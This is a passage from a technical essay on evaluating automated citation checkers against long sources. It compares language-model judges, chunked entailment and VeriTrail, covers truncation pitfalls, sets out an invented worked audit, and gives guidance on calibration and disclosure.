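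| Onweller and colleagues, factual check | The facts are supported or consistent | Fail |

The claim can therefore pass or fail without any disagreement about what the report contains. Such claims may be common, because partial support was frequent in WiCE. The source backed about three quarters of the average partially supported sub-claim, which is enough to meet a standard of "most information" but should fail under the AIS standard.

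Hirsch and colleagues used both of their wordings in the same procedure and did not measure how much the difference between them changes verdicts. Metropolitansky and Larson tried a second prompt, from the project that supplied their book data. It gave worse results for every method except GPT-4.1 Mini on books, but the two prompts differ in more than their grades.

A middle grade can also be hard to apply consistently. Haan gives three examples of claims that overstate their sources:

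- "Exercise guarantees a 50% reduction" in heart disease risk, from a source that gives "up to 50% in some studies", counts as partially supported.
- Vitamin D "prevents all cases of osteoporosis", from a source that describes varying effectiveness, counts as uncertain.
- Coffee "cures cancer", from a source that calls the evidence inconclusive, counts as unsupported.

The last is clearly the worst, but there is little obvious reason to grade the first two differently. A citation checker can avoid the problem by passing a claim only when every part of it is supported, and by using the middle grade only to tell the editor what to fix. The judge should also list the unsupported words. One version of Hirsch and colleagues' prompt includes a field for them.

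### Results on whole books and 1,479 articles

Metropolitansky and Larson compared VeriTrail with retrieval, chunked entailment and language-model judges that read the whole source. VeriTrail works backwards from an answer through the intermediate texts that produced it, such as chapter summaries, to the original source. At each stage, it selects evidence and then gives a verdict. Its strict setting rejects a claim after one failed stage, and its lenient setting rejects a claim after three in a row.

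The table shows what share of supported claims each method accepted and what share of unsupported claims it rejected. All the language models received the same verdict prompt, including the instruction to quote evidence.

| Method | Books: accepted | Books: rejected | News: accepted | News: rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VeriTrail, strict | 82.8% | 86.5% | 76.2% | 89.8% |
| VeriTrail, lenient | 96.4% | 70.8% | 96.7% | 55.9% |
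| Retrieval of 15 chunks, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 69.8% | 90.5% | 57.5% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, large chunks | 77.7% | 60.4% | 95.4% | 43.3% |
| AlignScore, small chunks | 73.6% | 61.5% | 70.3% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, whole source | 90.3% | 31.2% | 45.1% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, whole source | 98.7% | 17.7% | 93.8% | 29.1% |

On books, both whole-source judges were far too lenient. The percentages imply 96 unsupported claims, of which GPT-4.1 Mini accepted 79 and Gemini 66. Their balanced accuracy was 58.2% and 60.8% respectively, below the 67.5% of AlignScore, a much smaller model. On news, Gemini was too strict and rejected more than half of the supported claims.

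Overall accuracy would not have revealed the leniency, because about 86% of the book claims are supported and a judge that accepted every claim would be right that often. By my calculation from the published rates, GPT-4.1 Mini was right about 88% of the time and the strict version of VeriTrail only 83%, although VeriTrail caught nearly five times as many unsupported claims.

A stricter threshold probably wouldn't have fixed GPT-4.1 Mini's poor results. In another test, the researchers asked it for each verdict three times and used the share of "fully supported" answers as a score. This score had an AUC of 0.67 on books and 0.61 on news, compared with 0.81 and 0.76 for retrieval with GPT-4o. Three answers give only a coarse score, but the gap is large.

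These results are a reason to be cautious about whole-source judging, but they don't fairly test it on an ordinary citation. The average book is about 10 times as long as the trial report, and the news collection is about 100 times as long. The retrieval method also used a different model from the whole-source judges, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading more text. Both judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) and GPT-4.1 Mini (2025), are older models, and those released in 2026 may do much better.

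### Full papers against searches within papers

Choi and colleagues made a closer comparison by changing how much text the same model, Kimi-K2, could read. Their agent normally searches within a paper for passages that match a query. When they let it read the full paper instead, token use doubled and accuracy rose by 3.07 points, or four more correct answers on the benchmark's 130 excerpts. Results for this model varied by about 2 points from run to run, so chance could explain much of the improvement.

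The task also differs from citation checking because the agent has to find the missing paper, which it can often identify from a distinctive method or dataset without confirming every detail of the claim. A checker has to confirm those details, so it may gain more from the full text.

In another of their tests, which is closer to the task, GPT-4o judged human-written claims against the papers cited for them, using either the abstract or the full text. It accepted 17% of the citations with the abstract and 36% with the full text (16% and 38% when the prompt included examples). Even with the full text, it rejected over 60% of citations that the benchmark treats as correct. Choi and colleagues attribute such rejections to limited knowledge of the field and small differences in terminology. Some rejections may have been right, since authors also cite papers for background or credit.

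### Labelling chunks first, then reading everything

A checker can combine the two approaches by having a language model label the chunks and then read the full text. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, give the results for a design of this kind, the checker described earlier that treats the combined chunk verdict as provisional. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o mini splits the answer into claims, without seeing the source.
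2. It labels each claim against overlapping windows of 25 sentences. A contradiction in any window takes priority over entailment, and entailment takes priority over "not in context".
3. It checks each claim again, this time against the full context. If the earlier label was "entailed" or "contradicted", the prompt points to the relevant window. If it was "not in context", the model searches without a hint.
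4. The checker flags the answer if any claim ends up with a label other than "entailed".

For the 40% claim, the window with the interim analysis should produce "entailed". The final analysis gives no figure, so its window may well produce "not in context", which leaves "entailed" as the combined label. The model then reads the full report with a pointer to the interim passage and instructions to check whether other text changes that passage's meaning. The model could then find the final analysis, although the pointer might also cause the model to overlook it.

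Every window would probably return "not in context" for the claim "an interim 40% fall in relapses did not hold up in the final analysis", so the model would search the whole report for both analyses.

The next table shows what each stage contributed. Precision is the share of flagged answers that contained an error, and recall is the share of faulty answers that the checker flagged. The single-prompt version skips the splitting and the windows.

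| Test set | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAGTruth++ (408 answers) | Single prompt | 0.861 | 0.630 | 0.727 |
| RAGTruth++ | Windows only | 0.851 | 0.655 | 0.740 |
| RAGTruth++ | Windows, then full context | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.776 |
| RAGTruth-Enhance (2,675 answers) | Windows only | 0.811 | 0.881 | 0.845 |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | Windows, then full context | 0.781 | 0.920 | 0.845 |

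Yu and colleagues conclude that splitting the answer and checking it locally provides most of the benefit. This is true for locating the unsupported words, where the full procedure had an F1 of 0.404 and the single prompt 0.081, but not for deciding whether an answer contains an error. On that task, the windows added 0.013 to the single prompt's F1, while the second reading added 0.036.

The rates imply that the second reading made the checker flag about 10% more answers on RAGTruth++ and 8% more on RAGTruth-Enhance. If it had mainly cleared true claims with split evidence, the checker would have flagged fewer. Every claim in a newly flagged answer must have been labelled "entailed" at first, so the model caused passing answers to be flagged more often than it cleared flagged ones. That is encouraging for claims like the 40% one, but on RAGTruth-Enhance false alarms rose by about a quarter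 and overall F1 did not change.

These contexts are only dozens of sentences long. A 50-sentence context makes three windows, while the trial report's 450 sentences make 30, so there are ten times as many chances for a false contradiction to override everything else before the second reading. Having more windows may lower precision, which fell from 0.679 to 0.636 in tests with shorter, 15-sentence windows when increasing the overlap from 5 sentences to 10 created more of them. The results don't show whether the second reading could correct so many errors, or how well it works on a text nine times as long.

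### Agreement with human judges

Hirsch and colleagues provide the most direct recent check of a judge on deep-research citations. Two graduate students labelled each of 50 sentences from one system, and a third person settled disagreements. The judge, gpt-5-mini, matched the human label in 76% of cases. Adjusted for chance, its agreement with the human labels was 0.62, compared with 0.71 between the two students.

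With 50 sentences, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 86%. The comparison also used six labels, several of which were for different citation errors, so agreement on a simple pass or fail may have been higher. More importantly, the 76% doesn't measure how well gpt-5-mini judges claims against whole sources, because the students and the judge compared each sentence with the material the writing agent had received, which was often notes or excerpts. In one of the paper's examples, the judge marked parts of a sentence as hallucinated because the notes did not contain them, although the cited page discusses some of those points.

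Changing the judge can matter more than changing the procedure, but a more capable judge isn't necessarily better calibrated. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7, a stronger model, recall on RAGTruth++ rose from 0.718 to 0.983 and F1 from 0.776 to 0.887. On RAGTruth-Enhance, recall rose from 0.920 to 0.992, but precision dropped from 0.781 to 0.663. The counts in the paper suggest that roughly 60% of the answers in this set contain an error. If so, GLM-4.7 flagged about three quarters of the error-free answers, compared with about two fifths for GPT-4o mini.

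The human labels are uncertain. When annotators reviewed the 408 answers in RAGTruth++ again, the number of marked errors rose from 86 to 865. To build RAGTruth-Enhance, Yu and colleagues had a language model flag disagreements with the original labels, and two of the researchers reviewed the flagged cases. They left the other labels unchanged after finding more than 98% of a sample of 70 correct. This probably improved the labels, but it may also favor checkers that judge similarly to the flagging model.

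### What can still go wrong

Onweller and colleagues note that earlier research found position bias in language-model judges, and that newer reasoning models still have biases. Much of that research concerns the order in which a judge sees competing answers. A judge checking citations might instead treat evidence differently depending on whether it appears at the start, middle or end of a source, but the tests above don't show whether this happens. Metropolitansky and Larson shuffled the news articles before each GPT-4.1 Mini verdict, which spreads out any position effect but doesn't measure it. A developer could run the judge twice, with the claim before the source and then after it, and have a person review any disagreements. That would double the cost and still miss cases where both runs make the same mistake.

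A judge can also overlook a detail in a long input. In Metropolitansky and Larson's test of batch sizes, described earlier, VeriTrail accepted 81.4% of supported news claims with 40 sentences per batch, but 73.6% with 160 or 320. VeriTrail rejects a claim if it finds no evidence, so the drop is consistent with missed evidence, though it amounts to only about 11 claims. If a judge missed the trial report's final analysis in the same way, it would wrongly accept the claim.

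A judge can be lenient because of how it reads as well as because of its scale. Yu and colleagues found that their checker sometimes treated a cautious statement and a definite restatement as equivalent because they covered the same subject. Such a judge might accept "the drug cut relapses by 40%" even if the source sentence describes the figure as preliminary. The prompt can reduce this risk by asking separately whether the claim is more certain or more general than the source.

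Outside knowledge causes judges to wrongly pass claims that are true but absent from the source. The human annotators who labelled the news data for Metropolitansky and Larson were told, for example, to mark "The capital of the United States is Washington, D.C." as lacking evidence if the articles did not support it. Judges receive similar instructions but may not follow them reliably. Outside knowledge can also hide small differences between the source and the answer. In one RAGTruth source, the plaintiff is "Joe Doe", but the answer calls him "John Doe". The original annotators missed the error, and a judge could miss it too because "John Doe" is the usual placeholder name.

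Page caps still apply, because a judge can read only the text the software passes to it. In the news test, GPT-4.1 Mini's window held about 80% of the articles, so a claim supported by only one article had roughly a one-in-five chance of having its evidence left out. Yet the judge rejected only 6.2% of supported claims. Many claims probably had support in several articles, but the judge may have accepted some without any evidence in the prompt.

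### The cost of checking 100 citations

The table compares the input tokens needed to check 100 claims, each citing a different source of 12,000 tokens. The counts include an assumed 33 tokens per entailment call for the claim and special tokens, and an assumed 1,000 tokens per judge call for the instructions, the claim and its surrounding text.

| Method | Model calls | Input tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
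| Entailment model, truncated at 512 tokens | 100 | 51,000 |
| Entailment model, 5 retrieved chunks of 400 tokens | 500 | 217,000 |
| Judge, the same 5 chunks in one prompt | 100 | 300,000 |
| Long-input classifier, whole source | 100 | 1.2 million |
| Judge, whole source | 100 | 1.3 million |
| Entailment model, 40 overlapping windows | 4,000 | 1.7 million |
| Entailment model on 40 windows, then judge on whole source | 4,100 | 3.0 million |
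| Judge on 30 windows, then on whole source | 3,100 | 6.3 million |

The retrieval rows exclude embedding the sources, and the judge rows exclude the tokens that the judge writes. Reading the whole source once takes fewer tokens than scoring overlapping windows. When a judge labels the windows, as in RT4CHART, its instructions make up nearly half of the input. Using a small entailment model for that step halves the total and leaves only 1.3 million tokens for the more expensive model.

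Metropolitansky and Larson spent an average of $0.06 per book claim with GPT-4.1 Mini and $0.38 with Gemini 1.5 Pro. If cost scales with length, checking the 100 citations against their whole sources would cost about $0.70 with GPT-4.1 Mini and $4 with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The actual cost would be somewhat higher because the model's written answer makes up a larger share of the exchange when the source is short. Human annotation cost about $1.65 per book claim, or $165 for 100.

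VeriTrail cost $0.90 per book claim with GPT-4o but $0.09 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the cheaper version still had better balanced accuracy than the other methods. For book-length sources, VeriTrail with Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore cost 50% more than GPT-4.1 Mini but was much more reliable. Reading all of a 12,000-token report is cheap enough that a developer can have a second model from a different company judge each claim too, and send any disagreement to a person.

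## Testing a checker on long sources

A test set of short sources can't show how a checker behaves on long ones. In *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, Khan and T (2026) studied Laya, a small model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Laya reads at most 512 tokens, including the question. None of the 1,221 ordinary test texts was long enough to be truncated. When Khan and T built longer documents with the deciding passage beyond the limit, Laya answered 26.4% of the questions correctly, about what guessing would give.

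A useful test needs documents as long as those the checker will be used on. The developer first records how much of each document the model processed, then has people label a sample. The next steps are to count false positives and false negatives by document length and set thresholds. Controlled tests can then help find the cause of the errors.

### Recording what the model read

The checker should store the source's length, the share of the source that the model read, the number of chunks, every chunk's score, and the number of claim tokens that reached the model. The last count is needed because truncation can remove the claim, as may have happened in the long-document test by Liu and colleagues.

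Truncating passages without reporting it can reverse a result. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compared two systems that answered questions about 24 research papers, one by retrieving passages from the papers and the other by browsing a wiki that a language model had written from them. GPT-5.4 judged whether the cited passages supported each claim, but the scoring script cut every passage to its first 1,500 characters, and Cochran did not report this in the first version of the paper. The cut affected 128 of the retrieval system's 132 cited claims, because its passages were about 2,500 characters long, but none of the wiki system's, because its excerpts were only about 430.

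With truncated passages, GPT-5.4 accepted 18.9% of the retrieval system's cited claims and 40.2% of the wiki's. With full passages, it accepted 53.8% and 41.5%, putting the retrieval system ahead. Cochran also repeated the truncated run to see how much GPT-5.4's verdicts varied by chance. The repeat changed 19 of the 132 verdicts, while using full passages changed 57.

A "truncated" flag can't replace these figures, because Laya's flag also comes on when the model received the deciding passage. The confidence score doesn't help either, since it averaged 0.57 whether or not the passage reached the model.

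A checker that retrieves passages should also record whether the search found the evidence, the model's decision, and the final verdict after any further rules, because an accuracy score alone does not show where errors arise. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports 62 errors on claims that had evidence available. In 56 of them, the model had received all the reference evidence, so a better search could have prevented at most six. In another of the paper's tests, the collection lacked the reference evidence for 37 of the errors, and the search missed it for 28 more.

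### Labelling a sample by hand

People should label a random sample of claims from each document-length band, including both claims the checker accepted and claims it rejected. The labelers need access to the whole document, but they shouldn't see the checker's verdict or the passages it relied on.

Highlighting can mislead readers even when the highlighted passages do support the sentence being checked. In a user study, *eTracer* (2026) tested readers on sentences that a source both supported and contradicted. Readers who saw only the supporting passages highlighted judged 23.4% of these sentences correctly, compared with 51.9% for readers who saw the contradicting passages highlighted too. A labeller who starts from the highest-scoring chunk could miss the trial report's final analysis in the same way.

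Cochran's hand check is a good model in other respects. Two people who did not know that the study compared two systems labelled 100 claims and agreed on 94. Cochran had decided in advance that the automated scorer would pass only if it agreed with them on at least 70% of claims, with a chance-adjusted agreement of at least 0.40. It agreed with one person on 54 claims and the other on 50 before the truncation fix, and on 69 and 65 afterwards, so it failed against both each time. In all the remaining disagreements, the scorer was stricter. The check also exposed the truncation, because both people accepted 14 of the retrieval system's claims that the scorer had first marked unsupported, and in 13 of these, some key terms appeared only after character 1,500. However, the labellers read only the cited passages, so they could not tell when another section of the paper corrected one.

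A random sample usually contains few unsupported claims. If 80% of claims are supported, a sample of 200 has about 40 unsupported ones. If the checker wrongly passes 25% of those 40, its true wrong-pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 38%. Sampling more of the claims the checker rejected finds more unsupported ones, but the developer then has to weight the results to match the original mix of passed and rejected claims.

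The sample should also include claims that copy most of their wording from the source. Godbole and Jia found that in summaries and long answers, the checkers they tested caught only about half of the unsupported claims of this kind.

### An invented audit of 1,000 citations

Suppose people have labelled all 1,000 citations in an audit and found that the sources support 800 of the claims. The checker accepts 80% of the supported claims, or 640, and 25% of the unsupported ones, or 50. It therefore accepts 690 claims, of which 50 (7.2%) are wrong, and reports a support rate of 69% when the true rate is 80%. Its verdict is right for 79% of the claims, slightly worse than the 80% it would get by accepting every claim.

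Dividing the same claims by length shows where the errors are.

| Source length | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Share of passes that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 chunk | 368 of 400 (92%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 3% |
| 2 to 10 chunks | 192 of 240 (80%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 9% |
| More than 10 chunks | 80 of 160 (50%) | 22 of 40 (55%) | 22% |
| All | 640 of 800 (80%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 7% |

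On the longest sources, the checker does no better than chance. This is not visible in the overall rates because half of the citations are to short sources. Real models can get worse at much shorter lengths. *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (2020) grouped its results into bands of 50 words and found that a model trained on MNLI got sharply worse once premises passed 150 words.

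The checker's wrong rejections and wrong acceptances partly cancel in the total number of claims it passes. At this audit's overall error rates, they cancel exactly when 55.6% of the claims are supported. For example, if 500 of 900 cited claims are supported, the checker wrongly rejects 100 and wrongly accepts 100. Its total of 500 is correct, but 200 of its verdicts are wrong, including 100 of its 500 passes.

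People can repair some of the errors by re-reading the sources. The next table assumes that they always reach the right verdict.

| Claims re-read | Number | Wrong passes left | Wrong rejections left | Reported support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 50 | 160 | 69% |
| Accepted only | 690 | 0 | 160 | 64% |
| Rejected only | 310 | 50 | 0 | 85% |
| All | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 80% |

Re-reading the claims that the checker accepted removes all 50 bad citations among them, but makes the reported score less accurate. Re-reading the rejected claims takes less than half the work and recovers 160 good citations, but the 50 bad ones remain, so the score is then too high.

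A developer can also correct the total without re-reading everything. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that is equivalent to

true support = (reported support − a) / (b − a),

where a is the share of unsupported claims that the checker accepts and b is the share of supported claims that it accepts. For the audit, this gives (0.69 − 0.25) / (0.80 − 0.25) = 0.80.

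In practice a and b are estimates. If they come from 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims, the method of Lee and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 94%. Labelling a random sample of 200 of the audit's own citations, without using the checker, would give a narrower interval, from about 74% to 86%. The correction is more useful when the same labels can be reused in many later audits.

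The correction also requires a checker that is clearly better than chance. On sources of more than 10 chunks, b − a is −0.05, so a one-percentage-point error in the reported score would move the corrected figure by 20 points, and no formula can recover a reliable total from those verdicts.

### Setting thresholds for each length

The same score can mean different things on short and long sources, because it depends on the number and length of the chunks. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) scored summary sentences against retrieved source sentences, first alone, then with one and two neighboring sentences on each side. On court judgments, AlignScore's average rose from 0.36 to 0.52 to 0.64, while SummaC-ZS's rose only from 0.36 to 0.39. With a threshold of 0.5, the added context alone could turn many of AlignScore's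 rejections into passes. Mujahid and colleagues treat the higher scores as an improvement, but they had no human labels and no set of false claims, so the test can't show whether wrong passes also rose.

For each length band, the developer can

1. divide the labelled claims into two halves, keeping claims that cite the same document together,
2. use the first half to find the lowest threshold that keeps wrong passes below a chosen limit, and
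3. measure both error rates on the second half.

The limit on wrong passes should depend on the number of labels. If none of 40 unsupported claims passes, the true rate of wrong passes could still be as high as 7%. Bands with very few labels are better merged. If no threshold separates supported from unsupported claims in a band, all claims in that band should go to a different checker or to a person.

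A threshold that gives an accurate estimate of the overall share of unsupported claims may not be the best one for judging individual claims. Godbole and Jia calibrated Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on one system's answers and used it to estimate the share of claims from five other systems that were unsupported. The table shows the average error of these estimates, in percentage points, on four parts of RAGTruth.

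| Method | News summaries | Recent news | Question answering | Business descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adjustment | 3.9 | 3.0 | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Correction formula | 15.3 | 10.5 | 7.2 | 26.9 |
| Threshold chosen to match the labelled total | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Threshold chosen for balanced accuracy | 14.8 | 10.2 | 20.2 | 19.3 |

Matching the labelled total worked best on all four, but the totals can match because the two kinds of error cancel out. That is fine for someone who needs only a total. An editor who acts on each verdict should instead set the threshold according to how much harm each kind of error does.

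The correction formula, which Lee and colleagues also recommend, made the estimate worse on three of the four. A likely reason is that a good writing system produces few unsupported claims, so its labels provide little evidence of how often the checker passes such claims. Godbole and Jia advise against calibrating on the system with the fewest errors.

### Controlled tests

Error rates on real citations show how often a checker fails but rarely why. In a controlled test, the developer changes one thing in a document whose correct verdict is known.

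| Change | Correct result | Warning sign | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move the evidence past the input limit | The claim still passes | It fails beyond a fixed position | Truncation |
| Add irrelevant text | No verdict changes | Supported claims start to fail | The relevant sentences carry less weight in a longer premise |
| Add irrelevant text | No verdict changes | Unsupported claims start to pass | More chunks, each with a chance of a false match |
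| Put a correction far from the supporting passage | The claim fails | It passes | Chunks scored separately, or poor use of distant text |
| Split the evidence between sections | The claim still passes | It fails | Chunks scored separately, or poor use of distant text |
| Re-score accepted claims with a wider window | Supported claims still pass | Many claims fail | Passages that supported the claims only out of context |

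Khan and T's test for truncation is easy to copy. They placed short texts with known answers inside filler to make documents of about 1,800 tokens, then moved each text through the filler in steps of 100 tokens. They repeated this with input limits of 512, 768, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. If the position where accuracy drops moves with the limit, truncation is the cause.

A checker can fail on long sources without a sharp drop in accuracy at its input limit. The released version of Laya answered 60.5% of questions correctly when the deciding text came first, but only 38.4% with 100 tokens of filler in front of it. Its accuracy was then so low that it could fall little further at the limit, and raising the limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens gained only 6.2 points. The same increase gained 21.6 points for a version trained on long documents. The documents were artificial and the task was not citation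 checking, so a citation checker may lose more or less accuracy than Laya did.

Tests of a language model that reads the whole source should also include cases where the evidence is in the middle. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that accuracy was generally higher with evidence near the start or end of the prompt. It also reports accuracy with the claim alone. Tests of a citation checker need this control, because a claim that passes without any source was judged from the model's own knowledge.

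Filler, the irrelevant text added to make a test document longer, should resemble the rest of the document. Laya's long-document training raised accuracy by 27.6 points when the test filler was office text like that used in training, and by 13.2 points when it was encyclopedia sentences. With filler from the study's other question sets, accuracy was 2 points lower than without that training. A test with only one kind of filler could make a checker look much better than it is.

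A related control removes the evidence and leaves only distractors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) chose distractors on related subjects and kept the number of passages the same, so that the size of the input wouldn't reveal that the evidence was missing. A model that still reaches a verdict does so without the annotated evidence. The paper cautions that the rate of such verdicts isn't a clean error rate, since a distractor may happen to bear on the claim.

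**Separating a correction from the claim's support.** This test needs three versions of the trial report: one without the final analysis, one with it directly after the interim analysis, and one with it 10,600 tokens later. The checker should accept the 40% claim only on the first version. If it rejects the claim on the second but accepts it on the third, it can recognize the correction but misses it when it is far from the interim analysis. Swapping the order of the two analyses shows whether the checker favors whichever comes first or last.

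Little evidence has been published on this. Khan and T gave the released version of Laya two texts with conflicting sentiment. The later text usually decided the answer when the two were adjacent, but neither had a clear advantage when 100 to 400 tokens separated them. Neither text was meant to override the other, whereas a final analysis should override an interim one. Mujahid and colleagues mention moving evidence around a document only as future work.

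To test whether a checker can combine evidence from different parts of a source, a developer can take a claim that depends on two neighboring sentences and move one of them to another section. The developer should also make a version with that sentence deleted. If the claim still passes in that version, either the remaining sentence was enough or the model didn't need the evidence, so the claim can't test for split evidence. Running the same model with and without chunking, as Godbole and Jia did, then shows whether chunking causes the failure.

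The developer re-scores each accepted claim against the highest-scoring chunk, then against that chunk with its neighbors, then against the whole section or document, and counts the verdicts that change. A person should read the claims the model now rejects, because extra text can also cause a wrong rejection. For Laya, scanning the document with a 312-token window was 7.8 points more accurate than reading it in one 2,048-token window.

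The test also needs a repeat run with nothing changed. In Cochran's study, such a rerun changed 10% to 14% of the verdicts, so if a language-model judge changes 12% of its verdicts when given a wider window, the wider window may not be the cause.

### What a published score should disclose

Anyone who publishes a citation score should state

- the model and its version,
- the input limit, and whether the claim shares it,
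- the truncation rule, including any cut made before the text reaches the model,
- the chunk length and overlap, and how many chunks the checker retrieves,
- the aggregation rule,
- the threshold and how the developer chose it,
- the distribution of source lengths, with the share of each source that the model read, and
- both error rates for each length band, with the number of labelled claims behind them.

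*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that authors should state whether a score is raw or corrected, explain what its confidence interval covers, and justify any use of one set of calibration labels to compare two systems. In Cochran's first run, the cut affected nearly all of one system's cited claims and none of the other's, so a single pair of error rates could not have corrected both scores.

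For the invented audit, the disclosure could be: "The checker accepted 69% of 1,000 citations (raw score). We used a DeBERTa entailment model with a limit of 512 tokens, including the claim. We split the sources into 400-token chunks overlapping by 100 tokens, and no chunk was truncated. We compared the highest chunk score for each citation with a fixed threshold of 0.5. Half of the sources fit in one chunk and a fifth needed more than 10. Against human labels for all 1,000 citations, the checker accepted 80% of supported claims and 25% of unsupported claims. For sources of more than 10 chunks, it accepted 50% of supported claims and 55% of unsupported claims."
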